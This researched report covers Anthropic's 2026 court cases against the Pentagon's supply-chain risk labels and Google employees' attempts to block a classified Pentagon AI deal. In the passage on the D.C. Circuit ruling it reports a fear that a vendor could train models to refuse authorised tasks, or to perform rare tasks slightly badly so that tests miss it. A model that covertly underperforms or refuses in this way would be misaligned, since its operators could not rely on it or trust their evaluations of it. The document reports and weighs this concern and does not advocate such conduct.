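Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Anthropic (2026) told the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, that one label rested on a military procurement law and the other on part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It challenged the military label before Lin in California, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February, and challenged the other label directly in the D.C. Circuit.

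Congress passed the military law because it feared attacks on Pentagon systems through a globalised technology industry. The law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. According to CGTN (2026), Anthropic was the first American company to publicly receive such a label.

In the California case, Lin blocked the military label and the two orders on 26 March while the case continued. She called the government's conduct "Orwellian" and "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people and companies for what they say. Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and it could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

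On 8 April, however, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the other label, although they accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the judges decided by weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". They agreed to hear the case quickly. When Google's employees wrote to Pichai 19 days later, one label was blocked, the other was in force, and it was unclear which ruling would last.

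#### Lin's ruling on retaliation

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

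The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term would have led the Pentagon to see the same risk even if Amodei had never spoken publicly. Lin was not persuaded. The two red lines had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and cleared it for classified work. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo by Michael, who gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

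The timing is weaker evidence than Lin claimed. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a final refusal to sign, so a government angry only about the refusal would also have acted on the 27th. Michael's memo is much stronger evidence, because an official worried about sabotage has little reason to complain about a company's public relations. The appeals judges, however, gave Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the label in their April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced.

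By August the government had also abandoned much of its technical case, and its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic. Michael had warned of "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during an operation. The government now accepted that Anthropic had no access to the models once the Pentagon deployed them, as the company had told the appeals court in April. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

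Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before punishing it, and gone beyond the procurement law. She rejected another claim that Trump had exceeded his powers as president. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

#### The appeals court upholds the other label

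Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second label against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear concerns future models more than the one already installed, because Anthropic could train the next version to refuse certain tasks.

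Neither side in the California case disputed that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. Those tests would probably catch a model that openly refused military tasks, but they could miss one that did a rare kind of task slightly badly. However, a hostile employee at any AI company could cause the same problem, and the Pentagon did not label the other companies.

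Katsas held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job, and that he had stayed within both the 2018 Act and the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. Because the two courts applied different laws, both rulings can stand for now, though the courts disagree about whether the Pentagon's fear was credible. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar its use in defence work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its non-military business with defence contractors.

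On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed earlier rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are not many, but they make a rehearing a realistic prospect. At the start of December, Anthropic had one victory and one defeat, and neither was clearly final.

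### Should a supplier have a veto?

The Pentagon's best argument is that if Anthropic's terms forbid an operation that the law allows, a private firm has overruled people who answer to the public. Americans elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which makes the laws and pays for the weapons. Officers who break those laws can go to prison. Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the point after the April ruling when he said that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

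There is also a practical argument for the Pentagon's position. If missiles were approaching a ship faster than a sailor could approve each shot, and a system built on Claude could direct the defence, the crew would have only seconds to decide whether a ban on lethal autonomous warfare applied, a question lawyers could debate for weeks. A commander using models from several suppliers might also have to remember what each supplier's policy allows. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, criticised Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) for discounting the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

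Michael believed he had already seen a sign of this. During a military operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive had apparently questioned the use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor. Nobody has established whether the executive was worried about the operation's morality, its legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the label was applied that the company had no objection to it. The incident is weak evidence of a veto, though a commander could reasonably dislike having a supplier who asks such questions in wartime.

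All this gives the Pentagon a good reason not to buy Claude, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to sell on the Pentagon's terms. Amodei had conceded that military decisions belong to the government, and he claimed a say only over how his own product was used. "Veto" is also a strong word for a contract term that the company could neither monitor nor enforce. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May that the government can decline to buy Claude if it doesn't meet the government's needs. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked, and even Thayer accepts that a company may turn down the government's business.

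Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about what the label meant for them. In its October petition, Anthropic argued that the appeals ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. CCIA, one of those associations, criticised the September decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of where they stand.

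The Pentagon had a reason to do more than stop buying from Anthropic. Claude had reached it largely inside other companies' products, so keeping the model out required some way to tell contractors not to use it in military systems. That would justify a narrow exclusion, and perhaps even the label that the appeals court upheld, but not Hegseth's order of 27 February, which would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to run its payroll. Lin did not find until August that the procurement law gave him no such power. In April, any supplier thinking of refusing the Pentagon had to consider that it might lose other customers as well as the contract.

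## February to April 2026: attempts inside Google to prevent a deal

Google employees began organising against a classified Pentagon deal in the last week of February, while Anthropic was facing Hegseth's ultimatum. They signed an open letter with OpenAI staff, petitioned Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and supported Anthropic in court. Alex Turner, a research scientist on DeepMind's AI safety team, wrote a 25-page proposal for the terms on which Google could sell AI to the military. The protests worried some Pentagon officials, but Google signed the deal.

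The fullest account of these attempts is Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay he published on his own website on 15 July, five weeks after leaving over the contract. He gives dates and quotes messages, but he led the unsuccessful campaign he describes, and he criticises people who do not seem to have told their side in public. Press reports confirm the petition, the court brief and Dean's support for Anthropic. Turner is almost the only source for his private dealings with managers.

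### The open letter and the petition to Jeff Dean

The organisers of the open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", said they were unaffiliated with any AI company or political group. They verified signatures but let signers stay anonymous. By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The signers wanted both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

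The number of signatories had grown to nearly 900 by 10 March, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put it at almost a thousand. Even if nearly all of them had worked for Google, they would have been about half a percent of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees.

The signers believed the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear "that the other will give in". A company that refuses alone loses the work to a rival, and the Pentagon still gets its AI, but if all the leading companies refuse, the Pentagon has to accept limits or do without the best models. The signers hoped to make a joint refusal easier by showing each company where the other's staff stood.

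But xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by 23 February, and OpenAI announced a deal on the 27th. These deals ended any joint refusal. Google could still decline on principle, but the Pentagon would have at least two other suppliers.

The petition to Dean was internal. Dean co-led the Gemini project and had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. In February he had posted on X that mass surveillance "violates the Fourth Amendment", which bars unreasonable searches under the US constitution. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) described him as the most vocal executive on the issue.

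Turner wrote the petition. On 26 February he had posted in a DeepMind discussion channel that Google should "stand strong with Anthropic", and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google frowned on organising through large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted and approached them privately. With help from a few friends, he collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google Research in a day or two. By comparison, nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed the 2024 letter against military contracts.

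Press reports gave a lower figure. Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* counted over 100 signers of a letter asking Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed basic red lines. Turner quotes the same sentence from his petition, so the letter and the petition were the same document, which gained signatures after reporters heard of it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reports that the signers wanted Google to prohibit using Gemini for surveillance of American citizens and for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

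Many signers objected to warrantless surveillance of anyone, not just Americans. They explained in a footnote that they had left out this broader objection "to increase the probability of achieving our request". The narrower demand matched Anthropic's red line, which made it easier to defend. Turner later regretted the choice, because the signers had given up part of what they wanted before any negotiation.

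He also looked for help outside Google. On 25 February, at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, he asked the association's founder, Stuart Russell, to speak out. Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, told the audience that a company should be able to refuse such sales "without threat of economic destruction", and proposed polling the association's members on a public statement. By Turner's account, the association never held the poll or issued a statement, and its interim director gave several reasons, including a need for more time.

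### The court brief and the Pentagon's doubts

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and DeepMind filed an amicus brief, which lets people who are not parties to a case advise the court. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, organised it. Turner counts 18 signers from DeepMind and says he was responsible for eight of them. He also asked Dean, who signed. Nolan notes that the employees signed in a personal capacity.

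They argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI and, in Turner's summary, that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. They did not ask Google to refuse anything. Turner separately sent memos to Google's lawyers proposing that Google file its own brief. He argued that if the threat against Anthropic stood, the government could use it against Google in every later negotiation. Microsoft filed a brief, but Google did not.

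The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the discussions traced this to 2018, when Google gave up Project Maven after staff protests. A former official told the paper the brief had added to the concern by reminding decision-makers of those protests. Some Trump administration officials feared that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out.

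Turner goes further and writes that the negotiations "hit a snag" partly because of the brief. That is plausible, but the passages he quotes describe wariness rather than a halt, and only one unnamed former official connects that wariness to the brief. Despite its doubts, the Pentagon still bought more from Google for unclassified work. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026) reported two days after the filing that Google was "quietly expanding" its Pentagon business while its rivals quarrelled in public. Google signed the classified contract less than six weeks after the Times report.

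The officials' doubts may even have worked against the protesters. A customer who fears that a supplier will walk out has a reason to demand firmer commitments, and a supplier that wants the contract has a reason to give them. Nobody has shown that this happened in Google's negotiations. The employees were trying to make a deal harder for Pichai to accept, but they could not control how he responded to the Pentagon's suspicion.

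### What managers told staff

DeepMind's leaders had been open about their general direction. At a staff meeting in January, Tom Lue, a vice-president for global affairs, said the company was "leaning more" into national security work, according to TechSpot, which cited Business Insider. Hassabis reportedly said at the same meeting that he was comfortable with this and that it made sense to support elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

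Through March, however, senior managers told Turner not to worry. In his paraphrase, they said the leadership cared about these issues too and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* also cites an unnamed DeepMind researcher, who said senior management had repeatedly insisted Google wouldn't give in. That researcher could be Turner, so this may not be independent support.

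The managers may have been sincere. Google had left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg saw, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. Its internal process could therefore stop at least some military projects. But according to press reports that Turner cited in his February post, Google was already close to an "all lawful use" deal for classified work and had accepted the same terms for unclassified work.

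Turner answered with a memo on why he expected Google to sign. He pointed to its large share of government contracts, its vague rewritten AI Principles and its record of complying with the government when less was at stake. Google also faced antitrust cases, which gave it a reason to avoid angering the administration. He circulated the memo widely among senior colleagues but doesn't think he persuaded them.

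Staff who did not ask seem to have heard very little. Another DeepMind researcher, who spoke to Nolan anonymously after the signing, said that Google had never clearly told employees it was negotiating, and that many still did not know about the contract. This account, the closest available to a second participant's, fits Turner's description of a few managers reassuring people privately while the company announced nothing.

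### Why Turner relied on one executive

Turner had first written to Dean on 9 February about Google's cloud sales to the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people in January. Dean agreed to have lunch several weeks later. By then, the Pentagon contract was Turner's main concern.

He did not expect a petition or the loss of a hundred ordinary engineers to move Pichai. He reasoned that an AI company depends heavily on a few people it can hardly replace, and that Dean was the clearest example at Google. If Dean told Pichai that he could not stay after such a deal, Pichai might fear losing Dean more than he feared Trump.

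Several senior employees told Turner that they would back Dean if he took a stand, but Turner did not want the plan to depend on them. If the threat required five people to resign together, Pichai could offer large bonuses to two of them. The other three would then doubt that leaving would achieve anything and would probably stay too. A threat from Dean alone would avoid this problem, but it required Dean to be willing to make it.

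Turner thought Dean's 2018 pledge already committed him to leave. Dean had promised not to "participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and an "all lawful use" contract would not rule them out. That reading is disputable because selling a general-purpose model is very different from building a weapon. Turner answers that a supplier can't escape responsibility by agreeing not to know what the customer does.

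### The terms Turner proposed

Turner thought Pichai might try to satisfy Dean with vague promises, so he wanted Dean to have specific terms to ask for. He took vacation days to write them, used a language model to help with the legal wording, and got comments from specialists in military and surveillance law. He later published a generic version, without Google's name, as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (Turner). Its details may differ slightly from the draft he showed Google's executives.

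#### Permitted and forbidden uses

The Framework would have let Google continue to work for the military on logistics, planning, translation, maintenance and communications. It would also have allowed research on autonomous systems, as long as nobody used them against real targets. Turner drew two red lines, which he called Standards.

Standard 1 allows a system that selects and attacks targets to use Google's AI only if an identifiable person makes an independent judgment about each attack. It applies even if Gemini is just one component of the system, and it covers non-lethal force. Turner excluded systems that work too fast for a person to evaluate their recommendations, which closes a gap in the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. An officer who approves a hundred targets after looking at each for a few seconds would therefore probably not meet the standard.

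Turner made an exception for defence against weapons already in flight. A ship's crew could let a system built on Gemini shoot down incoming missiles without approving each shot, but a person would still have to decide whether to attack the launchers. This exception addresses one of the better practical arguments against Anthropic's red line.

Standard 2 forbids using Google's AI to search bulk data for suspects. An agency could not have Gemini produce profiles, risk scores or predictions about individuals unless specific facts had already made each of them a subject of investigation. The ban covers data the government buys from commercial brokers as well as data it collects itself. The agency would also need a court order for each person who is American or on US soil, including Americans whose messages it picks up by accident while spying on foreigners.

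The rules are looser abroad. The military could use Gemini to analyse named subjects of lawful operations and, in an active war zone, to identify people it had not known about. Any attack on those people would fall under Standard 1. But an AI's output could never be the only reason for keeping someone under scrutiny, and no agency could begin an analysis just because of a person's religion, ethnicity or political views. These limits gave foreigners some of the protection that the petitioners had left out in February.

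#### The problem of the air gap

Turner also limited where each kind of work could run. Work involving either Standard would need a system that Google could monitor and suspend within 72 hours. On an air-gapped network without such oversight, Google would supply only models built for a narrow task, such as translation, after its researchers had removed other abilities as thoroughly as they could. The licences would expire after 12 months.

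This may be the most demanding part of the Framework. The Pentagon wanted general-purpose Gemini on its air-gapped networks. If monitoring requires a connection back to Google, Turner's terms would exclude most intelligence and targeting work on classified networks, which is fairly close to the refusal that employees demanded in April. If cleared Google staff could do the monitoring from inside the network, the terms would allow much more. The published text provides for cleared staff but also refers to a maintained connection to the company, so it doesn't fully settle whether that connection is required.

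#### The review body and the yearly report

A seven-member Defense AI Review Body, appointed by Dean as chief scientist, would check contracts against the Standards. At least four members would come from AI research, and one would come from outside AI, such as an expert in the law of war. Two would come from the teams that sell to or work with the government, and they would not review their own teams' contracts.

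Turner tried to keep the reviews from slowing sales. Contracts that clearly had nothing to do with targeting or surveillance could go ahead at once, and the body would review them afterwards. Turner describes the delay for other contracts as capped at 10 days, but the published text gives the body ten business days from when it has complete documents and lets it take up to ten more. If the body issued neither a hold nor an adverse finding in time, the contract could proceed.

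The body could advise against a contract but not veto it. If it found a problem, Dean or Pichai would have to either correct it or explain in writing why Google was going ahead. If at least six members still objected (five in a case about the use of force), they could take the matter to Alphabet's board. Turner included this last power partly to have something to concede in negotiations.

Everyone who worked on AI at Google would receive a yearly internal report on how many contracts the body had reviewed, how many it had found non-compliant and how often executives had overruled it. The report would leave out classified and commercially confidential details. Employees could also ask about the project they were working on and, if executives had overruled a finding against it, move to other work without penalty.

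The pressure on executives would have come mainly from their own staff. That seems weak, since Turner himself doubted Google would mind losing a hundred engineers. It might still have mattered over time, because researchers who learned every year that executives had overruled the reviewers could organise around facts rather than rumour.

Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's red lines are no substitute for public law* makes the more general objection that a company's red lines last only as long as its leaders want them. Turner tried to make any retreat visible by requiring executives to give staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings before abolishing the review body. They could not have dropped it as quietly as they dropped the weapons ban in 2025. He also meant the Standards to give way to any law Congress passed that was at least as strong.

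Hassabis had a different objection, which applied to boards of any kind. He told his biographer that such a board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that he had decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead. He knew how hard independent oversight was to secure because he had tried to negotiate it for DeepMind. Turner replies that an executive involved in the company's decisions faces the same crunch, with less transparency and with shares and friendships that discourage dissent.

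#### Audits of secret work

Two or three members of the body would hold top secret clearances. They would read the classified details and give their colleagues an unclassified summary, for instance, whether a system provides enough human control, with as much of the reasoning as they could safely share. If the others doubted the summary, they could appoint another cleared person to review the details again. The yearly report would show how often secrecy had prevented the full body from judging for itself.

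If a customer demanded "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the government's legal memos on the uses it intended. An auditor acceptable to both sides would then check compliance, so Google could learn whether the Pentagon was keeping its word without having Google's engineers read military secrets.

The weak point is the unclassified summary, because even a short verdict can disclose something secret. If a reviewer reports that a new system lacks human control over its attacks, colleagues without clearance have learned an important fact about a secret weapon. Turner argues that a member's verdict on a contract belongs to the company and is not a government document that officials can classify. But the Pentagon would have had good grounds to object, and a cleared employee could risk prosecution by revealing too much. Turner foresaw that risk and proposed that Google pay for an outside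 lawyer.

### Would the Pentagon have agreed?

The Pentagon would probably have turned these terms down. Hegseth's January memo called for "any lawful use" language in AI contracts, while Turner wrote that the company "will not accept" this as its standard. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the memo, points out that such language shifts responsibility for managing the risks to the government. Turner wanted Google to keep much of that responsibility. The Pentagon had also just broken with Anthropic over two restrictions, and Turner was asking for stricter versions of both, along with an auditor and access to legal memos.

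Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused, but argues that if Google had shown some independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. He adds that a second large company's defiance would have encouraged the rest of the industry, and that Google could have walked away if the Pentagon had still said no.

Turner's first reply came too late to help in March. He was drafting the Framework around 13 March, two weeks after OpenAI had signed, so the coalition would have required Google to act in January or February. His second reply is stronger, but it changes the proposal's purpose. The proposal would have given Google a reasonable public reason to decline, because the company could have shown that it had offered to do most military work and that the Pentagon had rejected the limits. Google would then have faced the same risk of retaliation as Anthropic,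 which Turner's terms could not reduce.

The objection is also stronger against some parts of the Framework than others. If OpenAI's account of its contract is accurate, the Pentagon had already accepted some oversight by a supplier, and Google could probably have asked for the same. The Pentagon was much less likely to accept bans on particular lawful uses.

Getting any limit into the contract itself would have been important. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal contracting rules. Lawfare explains that such agreements contain only the safeguards that the parties negotiate. If Google's contract is of this type, the company can't count on standard clauses to provide a protection it did not ask for.

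### What became of the proposal

Turner brought the Framework to a lunch with Dean in Mountain View on 17 March. He suggested that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner won't discuss the rest of the conversation. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least one binding limit in the contract. But Pichai could have refused to give in to a threat, so the contract alone can't establish whether Dean made one. When Dean left in August to found a start-up, Pichai tried over several meetings to keep him, which supports Turner's view that Google valued him highly.

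Without Dean's backing, Turner spent a week trying to move the proposal up through his managers. On 1 April he messaged Hassabis directly, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Neither replied at first. After a reminder, one referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months.

Turner told the senior staff that this was too slow because the Pentagon's deadline for the new contract language was 8 July. He asked them to decide whether Hassabis should look at the Framework again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not reply, according to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He allows that they may have had a legitimate reason he didn't know about. The policy staff may, for example, have known that the negotiations were nearly over,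 or thought a 25-page plan from a research scientist outside their department was unrealistic.

Turner heard of one other senior person who was working hard to stop the deal, but he does not name them. On the weekend before 27 April, he heard rumours that Google was about to sign the deal. He offered to help Dean however he could, and he signed a new letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. He did not think that was the right place to draw the line, but he preferred it to having no line.

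## 27 April 2026: what the letter asked, and whether its argument holds

The employees wrote to Pichai after press reports that Google was close to a classified deal. In March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had told Bloomberg that the department would "start with unclassified because that's where most of the users are" and then move to classified and top secret work. According to The Next Web, he confirmed that talks with Google about classified work were already under way. In mid-April The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two sides were moving towards "all lawful uses" of Google's AI. The signers cited that reporting in their letter, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026).

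AFP reported a statement from the letter's organisers saying that Google had proposed contract language to keep Gemini out of domestic mass surveillance, and out of autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) credits The Information with the same news. The proposed limits were close to those over which Anthropic had lost its Pentagon business. The organisers knew about them and still wanted Pichai to refuse, so they were objecting to the contract Google preferred as well as the one the Pentagon wanted.

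### What the signers wrote

The Financial Times published long extracts from the letter, which The Irish Times reprinted, and other outlets quoted more of the opening. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the signers introducing themselves as Google employees "deeply concerned about ongoing negotiations" with the Pentagon. They wrote that, as people who worked on AI, they knew these systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". They felt that their closeness to the technology gave them "a responsibility to highlight and prevent its most unethical and dangerous uses".

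They therefore asked Pichai to "refuse to make our AI systems available for classified workloads", as quoted in CBS News' *Hundreds of Google workers urge CEO to refuse classified AI work*. A workload is any job that a customer runs on a supplier's system, such as translating a memo or ranking targets.

The signers named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as examples of "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses, and said their concern "extends beyond" these. Unlike the February petitioners, who for tactical reasons had objected only to surveillance of Americans, they did not limit their objection by nationality. They wrote that, for now, rejecting all classified workloads was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not be connected with such harms. Otherwise, they argued, the harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

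They also appealed to Google's self-interest, warning that the wrong decision would cause "irreparable damage to Google's reputation, business and role in the world". In a passage quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026), they wrote that people were already dying and civil liberties were at risk because of misuse of the technology they were helping to build. They ended more warmly, recalling that Google's leaders had shown they could make the right choices "when the stakes are high". This presumably referred to Project Maven, since one organiser told the Financial Times that the campaign took "a lot of inspiration" from the protest against it.

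The letter's warning about Google's reputation echoed one from 2018, when the Maven protesters predicted that the drone contract would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. Google then did not renew the contract, so the prediction went untested. In 2026 the early signs were against it. A week after the letter, Nolan wrote that Google's deal had not drawn the same scrutiny as OpenAI's, even inside the company, where some staff had not heard of the letter.

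Taken literally, the request would have left much of Google's defence business unaffected. "Our AI systems" covers Gemini, but not the ordinary computing that Google can sell for classified networks under its 2022 cloud contract. The signers also didn't ask Google to leave GenAI.mil. But "classified workloads" is a broad term that would naturally include secret work for the intelligence agencies, whose networks are no easier for Google to inspect.

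Quartz, citing the news site Decrypt, adds that the signers also wanted Google to fully disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and create a permanent ethics board, with employees on it, to evaluate military deals. The CBS, AFP and Financial Times reports mention only the request to refuse. Decrypt may have seen more of the letter, or it may have confused it with another petition. DeepMind employees had asked for a similar board in 2024.

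### Who signed, and how many

DeepMind staff coordinated the letter. Two people involved told the Financial Times that two-fifths of the signers worked in the AI division and a similar share in Google Cloud, with the rest spread across Alphabet. If there were 600 signers, about 240 came from each of those two divisions. Bloomberg's description of the signers as "AI researchers" is therefore too narrow.

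About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research had already signed Turner's February petition, so the April letter is poor evidence that opposition among researchers had grown since then. The change in April was that a similar number of people from the unit that sells Gemini to the Pentagon also signed.

The organisers counted more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents among the signers, according to AFP. The Financial Times reported more than 18, even though it also included principals, a senior rank below director. The lower figure probably dates from earlier in the day. About two-thirds of the signers let the organisers use their names. The others asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, The Next Web reports. They had some reason to fear it, because Google had dismissed employees after the 2024 sit-ins.

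One organiser said in the statement to the press that "classified workloads are by definition opaque", and feared that the Pentagon might use Google's tools for "profiling individuals or targeting innocent civilians" out of public view. Another organiser told the Financial Times that there was "almost total consensus against the programme in DeepMind". The signatures don't support so strong a claim. In 2024, nearly 200 signers made up about 5% of the laboratory, so 240 would be about 6% if its size hadn't changed. Some people who agreed with the letter must have been afraid to sign it or unaware of it, but nobody knows how many.

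Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in Britain, signed under her own name. She told Bloomberg that the main response to employees' worries had been to encourage them to trust the leadership to sign good contracts. "But it's all left very broad," she said. AI agents worried her most because they can act with some independence, and she said selling them to the Pentagon was like "giving away a very powerful tool" along with any control over its use. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she resigned in October over Google's military contracts.

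On 27 April, the Financial Times reported more than 560 signers, Bloomberg more than 580, SiliconANGLE about 600 and AFP more than 600. The letter was probably gaining signatures as reporters wrote. Bloomberg attributed its information to the organisers, and AFP took its figure from their statement. Outsiders could not have checked the total because a third of the names were withheld.

Nolan published the figure of about 1,000 on 4 May, citing one anonymous DeepMind researcher. It is plausible, because news of the signed contract would have prompted more people to join, but it is less well sourced than the earlier figures. Even 1,000 people would be about half a percent of Alphabet's workforce. The Next Web estimates that some 800 Google employees had signed the February open letter with OpenAI staff, so the April letter began with less support. It also asked for more and was addressed to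 the signers' own chief executive.

The letter also came very late. Bloomberg published its article about the letter just after 9 a.m. California time, and Google signed the contract at 4 p.m., so Pichai probably had only a few hours to consider it.

### The argument from secrecy

The signers' main argument can be laid out in four steps:

1. The Pentagon could use Gemini in ways that would be gravely harmful.
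2. On classified networks, Google could neither know about these uses nor stop them.
3. No assurance from the Pentagon can replace that knowledge and power.
4. So only refusal guarantees that Google has no part in the harm.

If "guarantee" means certainty, the conclusion follows. But to conclude that Google should refuse, the signers also had to believe that the guarantee was worth the consequences, including the loss of all the harmless work Google would turn down and the punishment it might face. They did not argue in the published extracts that it was worth them, and much of the disagreement over the letter is about whether it was.

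### How bad could the uses be?

The signers only had to show a realistic chance of something very bad, not that the Pentagon would probably misuse Gemini. Google also couldn't answer them just by pointing out that the Pentagon had to obey the law, because officials can call an operation lawful when the people who built the software would consider it a grave wrong. Turner made this point in a February message to DeepMind colleagues, which he reproduces in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He noted that the Pentagon had claimed it was legal to kill more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela, most of whom he thought were probably innocent fishermen. Readers may accept his point even if they doubt that most of those killed were innocent.

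The letter's brief remark that AI can "centralize power" has a serious idea behind it. A government that wanted to watch millions of people used to need thousands of analysts, some of whom would object, leak documents or do the job badly. With a good model it needs far fewer people, so fewer can refuse.

The point about mistakes is harder to assess. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan there were "huge risks" because Google was offering general-purpose models that nobody had specifically trained or evaluated for such purposes. But human analysts also make mistakes, so the point depends on whether they make more or fewer with Gemini's help. A model that checks a list of targets against the known locations of hospitals, for example, might save lives. Because the work was secret, neither Google's employees nor the public could compare analysts' mistakes with and without Gemini.

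The same researcher worried more about precedent than about current models. If companies get used to handing over general-purpose AI with few constraints, he argued, they will find it much harder to tighten the terms when the models are more capable. This is a good reason to settle the terms early, but it is little evidence of what the Pentagon would do with Gemini in 2026.

### What could Google see and stop?

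The Pentagon's requests on an air-gapped network do not reach Google. According to Turner, managers often reassured staff that the Pentagon was getting "only API access". He calls this misleading in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, because the phrase suggests that Google can scan the requests.

He also gives an example of how little a supplier may learn. When he published his essay in July, Anthropic's Amodei still did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. If Anthropic could not find out after such a notorious bombing, Google was unlikely to know more about ordinary operations.

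*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC story, quotes a similar judgement from Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October. Kirsch said that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI, and only limited knowledge of how it was deployed. His wording was tentative, and a researcher without access to the classified work would not necessarily know whether this was true.

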